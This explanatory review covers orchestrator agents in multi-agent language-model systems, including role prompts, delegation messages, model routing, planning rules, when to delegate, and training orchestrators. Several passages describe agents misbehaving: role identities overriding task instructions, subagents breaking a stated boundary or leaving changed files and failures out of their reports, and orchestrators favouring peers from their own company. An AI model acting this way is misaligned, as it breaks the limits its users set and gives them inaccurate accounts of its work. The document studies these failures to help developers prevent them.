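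A role description can also include motives, which may conflict with the task's instructions. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an environmental policy game as an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Each agent chose one of two actions without seeing the others' choices. The researchers varied whether agents received an identity description and whether they saw a payoff table showing the points each combination of choices would earn them. They used 53 scenarios and four open models.

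In 12 scenarios, the payoffs favoured pollution and inaction. The stable outcome was for all four agents to choose accordingly, because none could then gain by changing only its own choice. Qwen-32B reached this outcome in none of 60 runs with identities and visible payoffs, but in 54 without identities. Removing identities raised the smaller Qwen model's count from 0 to 39. Llama and Mistral did not reach the outcome under any condition.

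Removing the identity may not explain the whole shift of 90 percentage points, because the prompt without an identity also told agents to "choose an action based on the payoff information provided". That operating rule could account for much of the difference. The paper also describes the labels inconsistently. According to the main text, both versions keep the role names, but the neutral prompt in the appendix calls each agent only a numbered player. The agents without identities did not simply follow the payoffs either. In the other 41 scenarios, where the payoffs favoured environmental action, removing the identities with payoffs visible cut Qwen-32B's rate of stable outcomes from 74.6 to 16.6 percent. All four agents were peers, so for orchestrators the study is only a warning that a role with its own interests may work against the user's goal.

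### Tests of authority

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) varies a manager agent's authority while keeping its title the same. A team of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) produced two market reports on each of 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles. For one report, the manager could only comment and pass the work on. For the other, its prompt gave it "absolute authority to force a Loop-Back if the current output is corrupted", and it could require up to two revisions.

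Teams whose managers had this authority used 51.5 percent more tokens, and their reports were no better. A panel of five models rated the reports from teams without it slightly more useful, at 4.72 against 4.62 on a five-point scale (p = 0.009), and somewhat clearer. Managers used their authority in 32 of the 43 runs. Their writers' first drafts did not differ significantly from the other teams' reports. The typical revision kept 88 percent of the text but softened its claims, adding hedging words such as "may" and "could".

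The difference in quality is less certain than the difference in cost. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the version without authority about half the time (21 of 39 choices, excluding ties). Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority is worthwhile when the manager can verify the work. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it because nearly every report already had the checkable specifications right.

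This manager was more like an orchestrator than any other agent in these studies, because it routed work, reviewed it and could end the run. However, it did not divide the task, and the order of work was fixed. The manager with authority also saw the whole record, while the manager without authority saw only the latest output, and the harness blocked revisions in that version. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of these differences and the sentence in the prompt.

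### Is a role line worth keeping?

A short label can convey many expectations that a developer might not think to list. It can also set a suitable tone for messages to the user. When several agents share a conversation, names show which agent a rule refers to. A model can't apply the rule "only the orchestrator may end the run" unless it has been told whether it is the orchestrator.

The last of these reasons is the strongest, and a plain functional name is enough for it. A title such as "chief executive" brings further associations, and the developer doesn't control which ones the model will act on. The evidence for harm is mixed and comes mostly from irrelevant identities and older or smaller models, so there is no strong case for deleting "You are the orchestrator" from a prompt that works. There is also no good evidence that a grander title improves delegation or checking.

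Character descriptions are harder to justify, because a developer who wants a particular behaviour can usually name it. In the dependency example, "careful" could mean reading every diff, running the full test suite or asking the user before each upgrade. In line 7 of that system message, the developer asks for only the first two, a distinction the word "careful" could not convey.

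## How do planning and delegation rules change what the orchestrator hands out?

Planning and delegation rules can change how often an orchestrator delegates, what it writes to its subagents and which model it chooses. In the controlled experiments, they had much less effect on how many tasks succeeded. The clearest improvement was in a small model that gave up early unless the program around it kept a plan in view. Anthropic's delegation rules, which many developers have copied, come from experience with one product, and the company has published no experiment that tests them separately.

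### Anthropic's rules for its research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that early agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, kept searching the web for sources that did not exist, and distracted one another with updates. The lead agent's delegation messages were often as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others investigated supply chains in 2025, because the message did not divide the subject among them.

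Anthropic responded with a rule about the content of each delegation message and a rule about effort. Every message had to contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. The effort rule set numbers for different kinds of query:

| Query | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
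| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | No figure given |

Anthropic added the numbers because its agents were poor at judging how much effort a task needed. The lead agent still has to decide what kind of query it has, but that is easier. The exact numbers probably matter less, since Anthropic's cookbook prompt uses different ones.

Another rule in the prompt, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the system, is that the lead agent "MUST use parallel tool calls for creating multiple subagents" unless the query is straightforward. Creating subagents in parallel, together with parallel searches inside each one, cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex queries. The wording alone could not have done that, because the harness also has to run the calls at the same time.

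Anthropic tested the system with Claude Opus 4 directing subagents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and it scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Opus 4 agent. Anthropic does not give the two scores. In one example, the system found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent, which ran its searches one at a time, failed to do so. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so adding subagents roughly quadrupled token use.

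No ablation measures how much of the gain came from the prompt. The two systems compared differed in their prompts, number of agents, number of context windows and tokens spent. A test of the rules would remove only the rules and keep the lead agent, subagents and token budget the same. Anthropic's developers watched their agents work step by step, so their account of what went wrong is probably reliable, but it doesn't show how much each rule helped. The post mentions a prompt change that "might" raise success from 30 to 80 percent, but only to illustrate how large early improvements can be. It gives only one before-and-after figure for a change of wording, which was to a tool description. An agent tried a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote its description, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40 percent less time.

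### A delegation message with all four fields

In the dependency example, the orchestrator's message about the date library amounted to this:

```
Upgrade the date library from version 2 to version 3, run the tests
and report what changed.
```

With all four fields, it could read:

```
Objective:   Upgrade the date library from version 2 to version 3,
             with the full test suite passing.
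Output:      Every file you changed, with a reason for each, and the
             test results. If the upgrade cannot be done within the
             boundaries, name the file and the call that prevent it.
Tools:       Read the library's migration guide first. Change the
             version with the package manager, not by hand.
Boundaries:  Do not change anything in the payments/ folder. Do not
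             upgrade other packages. After two failed attempts,
             restore version 2 and report.
```

The boundaries now include the payments rule, and the output field helps even if the subagent breaks that rule. If the subagent must list every changed file, leaving one out makes the report false, and the orchestrator can detect the omission by comparing the list with the diff. The output field also gives the subagent an acceptable way to report that the upgrade is impossible, much as the instruction to answer "None" did for the mathematics problems with missing data.

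The limit of two attempts follows a suggestion in the UT Austin slides, which list a budget and a stopping rule as boundaries. In their sample message, a subagent has to find out why a schedule PDF is out of date. It may read files but not edit them, and it must stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes. A model can follow a limit on attempts more easily than a time limit, because it can see its attempts in its context but usually can't see the time.

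The developer would also have to change the orchestrator's system message. A better version of line 5 would be "Give each subagent an objective, the report you expect, the tools to use and its boundaries, including the rule in line 6." The orchestrator might still leave the rule out of one of its 14 messages.

Some orchestrators do more than write the message to each subagent. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Its orchestrator also chooses each subagent's role, files, background notes and model tier. The notes might list statements already known to be false, with counterexamples, or pass on what an earlier agent found in Lean's mathematical library so that the next agent doesn't repeat the search. In the dependency example, a note that a payments file calls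 a function missing from version 3 would have helped the second attempt.

### Choosing which model gets the work

DecisionBench tests how well an orchestrator chooses among models and what it needs to know about them. Gao and colleagues had 11 models from seven companies take turns as orchestrator, with the other ten available as peers. The 425 tasks came from three suites: 133 GAIA questions that require search and other tools, 132 τ-bench customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow an airline's or a shop's policy, and 160 multi-turn function-calling exercises from BFCL. Each model attempted every task under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 runs.

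In one condition, the orchestrator knew only the peers' names. In the other four, it also had profiles of their strengths and weaknesses, which came in three kinds. The first kind was measured. The researchers ran every model on a separate set of 105 tasks, a program labelled the steps with seven skills, such as information retrieval and numerical computation, and the profile listed the model's success rate for each skill it used. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 82 percent for complying with a company's policy and 55 percent for handling long inputs. The second kind was a set of summaries that two outside models wrote after reading the runs. The third was a rubric that one person compiled from companies' claims and public leaderboards.

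In three conditions, the researchers pasted a short version of the profiles into the system message and let the orchestrator open the full ones with a tool. In the last condition, the orchestrator had only the tool and the measured profiles.

The routing score is the share of delegations that went to the best-suited peer, meaning the one with the highest measured success rate for the skill the orchestrator had mainly been using. An orchestrator that chose at random among ten peers would score about 10 percent.

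| Information about peers | Delegations scored | Sent to the best-suited peer |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 48 (14.2%) |
| Curated rubric, pasted | 227 | 17 (7.5%) |
| Written summaries, pasted | 233 | 36 (15.5%) |
| Measured profiles, pasted | 250 | 52 (20.8%) |
| Measured profiles, on request | 122 | 36 (29.5%) |

Gao and colleagues conclude that developers should provide information about peers through a tool, not in the system message. They suggest that a pasted list encourages the model to pick a familiar name without reading the profile. Orchestrators sent a higher percentage of their delegations to the best-suited peer with profiles on request than with names alone, which seems to support this, but the advantage looks smaller in the counts. Delegations to the best-suited peer fell from 48 with names alone to 36 with profiles on request. The percentage rose because delegations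 to other peers fell much further, from 291 to 86.

The profiles may not explain all of that fall. All four conditions with profiles also added a paragraph about when to delegate, including an instruction not to delegate when the gain in quality would be worth less than the cost. The names-only condition had no such paragraph. The two conditions with measured profiles can be compared fairly, since they differ only in the pasted text. But a gap as large as that between 20.8 and 29.5 percent would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time even if the delegations were independent, which they were not, because a few models made many of them.

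The routing score mostly reflects how often orchestrators picked the one or two models that led on a single skill, the correct use of tools. In the conditions with profiles, 83 percent of the scored delegations fell under that skill, which is the program's default label for tool calls other than searches and calculations. The measured profiles contain the same success rates that define the best-suited peer, so an orchestrator could identify that peer by reading them. Orchestrators with these profiles still chose it less than a third of the time. The rubric came from other evidence, which could explain part of its poor score.

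### Why better routing did not improve quality

Average quality changed little across the five conditions, ranging from 39.3 to 40.8 percent on GAIA, 67.2 to 69.6 percent on τ-bench and 52.9 to 53.9 percent on BFCL. In a statistical model of all 23,375 runs, none of the conditions with profiles differed significantly from the names-only condition, and the largest estimated change was a drop of one percentage point.

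The main reason is that the orchestrators rarely delegated, so better routing had little to act on.

| Delegations per task | GAIA | BFCL | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Measured profiles, pasted | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Measured profiles, on request | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

With profiles on request, orchestrators delegated about six times per 100 BFCL tasks. Raising the routing score by 15 points sends roughly one more of those six delegations to the best-suited peer, which changes the result only if that peer succeeds where another would have failed. The same calculation for GAIA gives about three better-routed delegations per 100 tasks. The experiment could not have detected such a small effect on quality. On τ-bench, orchestrators delegated only 89 times in 7,260 runs, probably because the airline's or shop's policy already specified what to do.

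The best-suited peer may also have been only slightly better than the next one, or no better. Some success rates in the profiles come from very few attempts. Claude Opus 4.7's 82 percent for policy compliance, for example, is 9 successes out of 11, so one different result would have changed it by nine points.

Individual models' results changed with the profiles, some for the better and some for the worse. With profiles available on request, Gemini 3 Flash's GAIA score rose from 40.6 to 57.1 percent, and the share of its delegations that went to the best-suited peer rose from 11 to 33 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.5 to 6.8 points lower on GAIA in all four conditions with profiles than with names alone. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so chance may explain part of these changes, but a developer can't assume that the flat average applies to a particular model.

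### How much could perfect delegation add?

Gao and colleagues also estimated a ceiling, the score that perfect delegation might reach. For each task in the names-only condition, they identified the main skill required and assumed that the orchestrator gave the whole task to the peer with the best record in that skill. They also assumed that this peer would succeed as often as it had during profiling, that seeing only the orchestrator's description of the task would not hurt its performance, and that coordination would add no overhead. The last column of the table gives a more cautious estimate, in which peers reach only 70 percent of their earlier success rate.

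| Suite | Actual score | Ceiling | Gap in points | Gap if peers do worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 27 | 15 |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15 | 6 |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31 | 19 |

Much of the potential gain from closing these gaps would come from replacing a weak model with a strong one rather than from better delegation rules. MiniMax-M2.5 solved 17 percent of the GAIA tasks, and its estimated ceiling is 80 percent because a stronger peer would do all the work. As the orchestrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 93 percent of the same tasks at about 6 cents per task, compared with an average of 21 cents across all models. A developer who wanted this improvement could use Gemini from the start. The estimated ceiling isn't a strict upper limit, since an orchestrator that split a task among different specialists could in principle exceed it.

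Some orchestrators favoured peers from their own company. GPT-5.5 sent 19 of its 52 delegations to the only other OpenAI model, 3.65 times as many as random choice would predict. The ratio was about 1.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Claude models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the other Google model less often than chance would predict. A peer from the same company may have suited the task, so these ratios don't show that the decisions were wrong. Replacing the model names with neutral labels, such as "model A", would show whether the names affected the choice.

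### What a written plan does

A plan can change what the orchestrator delegates. Line 3 of the dependency example tells the orchestrator to group packages that have to be upgraded together, so that two subagents don't each receive half of one change. A plan can also preserve information. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan to a separate memory because the harness cuts off the context beyond 200,000 tokens. A list of open steps also helps an agent recognise what remains, such as 15 packages still to be upgraded.

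The most detailed evidence concerns this last use. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with and without planning on 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model worked without subagents. With planning on, the system message told the model to begin any task of about three or more steps by writing a to-do list, to keep exactly one step marked as in progress, and to mark each step as completed when done. The harness also reminded the model to create a list, supplied a tool for updating it, and showed the current list before every later turn. With planning off, all of this was absent.

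| Model | SWE-bench solved, off → on | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench solved, off → on | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

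Only the smallest model's gain on SWE-bench was statistically significant. With planning, that model's typical run lengthened from 5 turns to 40, and the share of its runs that ended before it had edited a file fell from 68.6 percent to 27.8 percent.

The two strongest models almost always made an edit anyway. Planning shortened their typical SWE-bench runs, from 108 to 74 turns for the large Nemotron model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly because they made fewer checks after editing. Fan and colleagues call the dropped checks redundant. Success rates barely changed, which supports this, although a few of the checks may have caught real errors.

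Along with the instruction to plan, the researchers switched on and off a harness feature that showed the model the list again before every turn. A line such as "Plan before acting" in DecisionBench's base prompt cannot do this. Testing the instruction without the repeated list would show how much the wording contributes. The experiment also can't show whether a plan improves the division of work, because none of the models had subagents.

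*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning rule on an orchestrator with subagents. All versions ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and did workplace tasks such as preparing a literature survey. One version could choose whether to consult a planning subagent. Another had the same subagents but had to consult the planner before starting work. The researchers had marked in advance which of the 166 tasks called for delegation. By that standard, the first version delegated too rarely and the second too often.

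Calls to the planner did not count as delegation, so the compulsory call cannot itself explain the increase. More likely, the planner tended to find parts to hand out because its job was to divide the task and plan the delegation. A third version left planning optional but replaced the general-purpose explorer and coder with specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report builder. It avoided both problems and had the best overall score of the three.

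## Can instructions teach an orchestrator when not to delegate?

Instructions can make an orchestrator delegate less, but there is little evidence that they teach it which work to keep. In DecisionBench, orchestrators with a rule against uneconomical delegation delegated fewer subtasks, and quality stayed about the same. In a more direct test, orchestrators allowed to supply facts they already knew did slightly worse than those that had to delegate everything, and a single agent with its own search tool usually beat both. Developers can achieve more by examining how a task divides before they provide any subagents. Training has also raised scores, though the orchestrators in those experiments had no tools to do the work themselves.

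### Delegating a search for unfamiliar facts

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared direct and delegated search on lists of simple facts. The lists included the release years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates, economic growth in four countries and the launch years of four products. The items are independent, so an orchestrator can easily give each to a separate subagent. Some facts dated from 2021 or earlier, so the models could have learned them in training. The rest dated from 2025 or 2026 and became available only after the models' training data ended.

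Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, each ran in four modes. In the two delegation modes, the orchestrator had no search tool, its subagents ran on the same model, and it received only their final answers. The table gives average accuracy.

| Setup | Facts before the cutoff | Facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
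| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

The two delegation modes differed only in one rule in the system message. The forced version prohibited the orchestrator from answering any part itself, while the optional version instructed it to answer the parts it knew and delegate the rest. Orchestrators with the optional rule answered 21 percent of items from memory, and some of those answers were wrong. For example, gpt-oss-120b dated the novel *The Room on Rue Amélie* to 2021, but found the correct year, 2018, when it had to delegate. The optional rule works only if the model can tell which parts it actually knows.

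However, an orchestrator that kept an item instead of delegating it had to rely on memory. Most orchestrators choose between delegating a task and doing it with their own tools, and only the comparison with the single agent is relevant to that choice. Across 32 combinations of model, subject and period, forced delegation scored lower than the single agent in 21 and higher in 10. GPT-5 had the largest drop, from 89 to 35 percent accuracy on growth rates for 2025. Qwen, usually the weakest of the four models as a single agent, scored higher with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons.

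The search limits may explain part of the average loss. A single agent looking up five books could divide ten searches among them in any way, while each subagent had only two. The orchestrator could send out another subagent, but the new one started without the previous one's findings.

### What gets lost between the orchestrator and the subagent

Some errors began in the delegation message. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with that title. The subagent correctly gave the song's year, 2015. When GPT-5 specified the type of work for a recent title, it named the right type 63 percent of the time in its own searches, but only 6 percent of the time in messages to subagents when it was forced to delegate.

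Other errors arose because subagents did not report failures. Websites refused 13 percent of the single agents' page requests and 17 to 20 percent of the subagents'. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another site, but an orchestrator that isn't told about it may send the next subagent to the same blocked page. On items affected by a refusal, single agents were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation and 52 percent under optional delegation. The affected items differed between setups, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

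Orchestrators also rejected or rechecked correct findings, although their system message said the subagent "specializes in answering factual questions". One rejected a correct publication date of 2016 because it remembered 2022. Open challenges like this followed at most 0.3 percent of correct answers, too few to explain much of the lost accuracy. More often, the orchestrator sent the same task out again, after 6.4 percent of correct answers about older facts and 8.8 percent of those about recent ones. Repeating the task is a reasonable precaution when the orchestrator can't see the evidence behind an answer, but it adds cost.

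Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix the reporting problem by telling subagents to report any page they could not open, then repeated the test on growth rates for 2025. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 43 to 51 percent with optional delegation and from 35 to 44 percent with forced delegation, while gpt-oss-120b's fell by eight or nine points in both modes. With only 30 requests per test, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the instruction may have had no real effect on either model. Either way, GPT-5 remained far below the 89 percent it reached alone. A separate instruction not to repeat equivalent searches also made little difference.

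### Which tasks benefit from several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. The models ran as single agents and in four kinds of team. In centralised teams, an orchestrator directed the other agents. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. Decentralised teams exchanged messages directly, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and direct messages. The prompts, tools and total computing budget stayed the same across 260 configurations.

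Centralised teams scored 80.8 percent higher than single agents on financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of the question separately. The percentage differences here are relative, so a gain of 80.8 percent would raise a score of 20 percent to about 36 percent. Decentralised teams gained 9.2 percent on web browsing. In the planning game, where each move depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that needed many tools.

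With a fixed budget, each extra agent leaves fewer tokens for the others, and the agents use some of those tokens for messages. The experiment therefore shows when dividing a given amount of work helps. A developer who can pay for more tokens, as Anthropic did with its research system, may see a gain where this study found a loss.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results when a single agent already scored above about 45 percent. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version, reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94 percent of validation configurations on two programming benchmarks. It presents the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. Some such relationship is almost inevitable, because a low score leaves more room for improvement. A developer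 can apply the threshold by testing a single agent first, but an orchestrator can't follow it as an instruction because it doesn't know how often it succeeds on tasks like the current one.

### Bridge edges

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the difference between tasks by drawing a run as a dependency graph. Each step is a point, and an arrow leads from one step to any later step that needs it. A later step needs an earlier one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would noticeably lower the expected value of the later action. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected parts. Different agents can do the two parts, and only the information carried by that arrow has to pass between them.

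Suppose the user in the dependency example asks for just two upgrades, a date library and an image library, and gives the versions in the request. The run could have seven steps:

```
D1  Read the date library's migration guide
D2  Find the calls that have to change          needs D1
D3  Install the new version and edit the calls  needs D1, D2
I1  Read the image library's migration guide
I2  Find the calls that have to change          needs I1
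I3  Install the new version and edit the calls  needs I1, I2
F   Run the full test suite                     needs D3, I3
```

The arrows from D3 to F and from I3 to F are bridges. The arrow from D1 to D2 is not, because D1 and D2 would still be connected through D3 without it. Cutting both bridges separates the date upgrade, the image upgrade and the final test from one another.

Yuan and colleagues measure context use by adding up all the earlier material the model carries at each step. For a single agent with T steps of equal size, the total is T(T − 1)/2, or 21 units here. Two subagents would carry 3 units each, and the final test would carry their two results, for a total of 8. They prove that cutting at a bridge never raises this total if the whole graph is known in advance. The measure leaves out the system message, tool descriptions and delegation message that each subagent needs,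 which could easily outweigh the saving in such a short run.

Now suppose the new image library relies on the new date library, so I3 also needs D3. This extra arrow removes both bridges, because D3, I3 and F now form a triangle, which stays connected if any one side is cut. One agent should do both upgrades, much like the instruction in line 3 of the example's system message to keep packages that have to move together in one group.

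The strict definition also rules out some work that divides easily. In the original example, the orchestrator first reads the versions from upgrades.txt. That step would lead into both upgrades, and both lead into the final test, so the arrows form a loop with no bridges. But neither upgrade depends on the other, and the orchestrator could copy the relevant lines into each delegation message. The graph is therefore more useful for working out what a subagent needs to know than as a strict test of whether to delegate.

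In practice, nobody has the graph before the run. Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE, a system that predicts bridges as the work proceeds, starts a subagent at each one and lets agents look up one another's results when they need them. They compared it with a single agent and three other multi-agent methods, all in the Codex harness with at most four agents. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

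| Benchmark | Single agent | Other multi-agent methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (writing a code library) | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna showed a similar pattern. The coding runs had many long-range dependencies and few bridges, while the research and everyday tasks were easier to separate. All four single-agent scores are above 45, so following the threshold from Kim and colleagues would have meant using no subagents on any of the benchmarks. That would have been a good choice for the two coding benchmarks and a bad one for the other two, although these benchmarks score success in different ways.

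The results support the general point that some tasks divide better than others. They are weaker evidence that SAIGE worked because it found bridges. The researchers measured its bridge predictions only on the everyday tasks. There, SAIGE identified bridges about as well overall as a rival method, TDAG, though with fewer false alarms, and scored 12 points higher. Switching off the lookups between agents lowered its score by 5.6 points, so communication probably accounts for part of the gain. Raising the limit from four agents to six lowered the score from 71.8 to 64.0.

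In one failed run, the task was to build the game Doom for a simulated processor, and the division of work missed the dependency between the simulator's memory layout and the build settings. As a result, the build agent kept adjusting the wrong settings while the testing agent kept asking for new builds.

### Anthropic's advice to remove subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised business customers to consider merging many of their subagents into one main agent. The advice covers planners, subagents that each specialise in one subject, and routers, which classify requests and send them on. The main agent instead loads specialist instructions, which Anthropic calls skills, when it needs them. In the company's comparisons across several customer deployments, a single agent with skills frequently produced better results than subagents or one long prompt covering everything,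 often at lower cost and with less delay.

Anthropic found that many companies had copied their organisation chart by giving each team its own subagent. One customer-facing agent had a dozen specialist subagents, which made it slow and made its tone hard to keep consistent.

The article gives three conditions, any one of which is enough reason to keep subagents. The first is that a single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up. The second is that several tasks need to run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards. The third is that a single agent struggles to choose the right tools, or that its system message contains conflicting instructions. These conditions closely resemble the three situations in Anthropic's earlier guide to multi-agent systems, so the company has changed its emphasis more than its criteria.

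This evidence is hard to weigh because Anthropic gives no scores and doesn't say how many deployments it compared. Customers with badly divided systems may also have been more likely to seek help. Moving to a single agent usually involves rewriting the prompt and cutting tools, and those changes alone could explain some of the improvement. Still, the advice is consistent with the controlled studies on tightly connected tasks. Following it also moves the decision from the orchestrator to the developer, who can remove a subagent that the orchestrator would otherwise overuse.

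### The case for fresh contexts and parallel work

The requests in *Lost in Delegation* covered at most five items, so a single agent's context had little time to fill up. Longer tasks are a better test of fresh contexts. Yuan and colleagues examined low-scoring runs on research and everyday tasks and found that single agents were more prone to losing track of the work as their context grew and stopping early.

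*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence with a system called POrchestra. Its subagents can pause at any point, explain what is blocking them and ask the orchestrator for a different goal, more context, other tools or a larger budget. They then continue with their history intact. With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, POrchestra solved 53.9 percent of GAIA2, a set of tasks in which circumstances change during the run, compared with 46.9 percent for the better of two single-agent designs. Its advantage was larger on longer tasks.

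All five rival orchestration systems scored lower than that single agent, so fresh contexts were not enough. The channel for requests probably mattered too. When the researchers removed a tool mid-run, POrchestra recovered in 92 percent of cases, after an average delay of fewer than two steps. The instruction in *Lost in Delegation* to report blocked pages addressed a similar problem, but a subagent could report only in its final answer.

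Across three benchmarks and three models, POrchestra outperformed the strongest baseline by an average of 9.1 percent in relative terms. Most of this gain came from GAIA2. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was one percentage point with each model.

Parallel work can be worthwhile even when accuracy stays the same, because the user gets the result sooner, as with Anthropic's research system. In the dependency example, the orchestrator sends out one group of packages at a time, which is slower but prevents subagents from changing the same files at once.

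### Training compared with written rules

Models can delegate very differently in the same harness. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks that required subagents. Palmyra X6 completed 86 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 85 percent, Gemini 3.1 70 percent, GLM 5.1 58 percent, Gemini Flash 3.5 45 percent and Qwen 3.6 42 percent. The researchers work for Writer, which sells both the harness and Palmyra X6. The whole evaluation had only 22 tasks across nine categories, one of which was delegation, so the exact ranking means little. A large gap between strong and weak models is plausible, but the study has no scores for the same tasks without delegation. A model can delegate badly and still do worse alone, as the older Qwen model often did in *Lost in Delegation*.

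Training can improve a small model's delegation. Feng and colleagues built training data from the requests that POrchestra's subagents made. After each request, the model judged whether an earlier decision by the orchestrator had caused the problem. If so, it wrote a correction, such as a clearer goal for the subagent. The researchers added the correction to the original prompt and recorded how the model's probabilities for its next decision changed. They then trained the orchestrator to produce those probabilities without the correction, a form of self-distillation. A second part of the training made decisions from successful runs more likely.

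The table shows each stage for Qwen3.5-9B as POrchestra's orchestrator.

| Training | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Imitation of expert runs | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Imitation and reward for success | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, reward and subagent feedback | 77.9% | 49.2% |

Feng and colleagues report an average gain of 10.0 percent over existing training methods, which matches the relative improvement over imitation alone. The feedback itself added 1.8 and 3.1 percentage points. The largest improvement, on GAIA2, came from imitating expert runs.

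In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator with reinforcement learning, which strengthens decisions that earn more reward. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks and their dependencies, and assigns each subtask to another model. A failed run doesn't show which decision was at fault, so the researchers returned to selected points in a run, kept the earlier steps unchanged, and had the orchestrator decide again and finish the task. They compared these branches to see which decisions led to better results. The rewards covered success, cost relative to the alternatives, and whether the plan could run at all.

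With Qwen2.5-7B as the orchestrator, E3-Orch beat the strongest baseline on all seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. On GAIA, with GPT-5-mini doing the subtasks, it scored 45.7 percent, compared with 43.1 for the best baseline with a trained orchestrator, 33.5 for the best orchestrator without training and 30.6 for the best single agent. Its score per token was 1.16 to 1.59 times that of the best baseline, but this measure counts only the text written by the models doing the subtasks, not the orchestrator's output or anything the models read.

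The trained orchestrator learned preferences that would be hard to write down in advance. During training, the share of calls it sent to the cheaper of its two models rose from 62 to 77 percent on GAIA but fell from 55 to 32 percent on a simulated household benchmark. Without the reward for low cost, the subtask models wrote 24 to 82 percent more tokens, and scores fell by less than two points.

A written rule is much easier to inspect and change than trained behaviour, and it works with models the developer can't retrain. Training needs graded tasks, many runs and access to the model's weights. Neither study tried to find the best prompt for the untrained orchestrator, so the gains from training do not measure how much it improves on good instructions. Feng and colleagues' method itself depends on written text to improve decisions, but each correction addresses a particular mistake using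 what happened afterwards, which a rule in a system message cannot do.

Neither experiment trained its orchestrator to choose between delegating a task and doing it directly. Both orchestrators could only delegate or finish, so they learned what to delegate, to which subagent and at what cost. To teach an orchestrator when not to delegate, researchers would have to give it the same tools as its subagents and reward it for doing a task itself whenever that gave a better or cheaper result.

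## Why are constraints in the system message ignored or lost?

A model may fail to follow a constraint it has read because the prompt contains too many other rules, the run has grown long, or another instruction contradicts it. A constraint can also be lost when one agent rewrites it for another. In the most detailed experiment on such handoffs, rewriting often turned a binding rule into a passing remark, and the next agent then broke it. No agent broke the rule when it was passed on unchanged. The strongest models tested in 2026 usually follow short, explicit constraints in a system message, so the handoff is probably the greater risk for an orchestrator.

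### Too many rules

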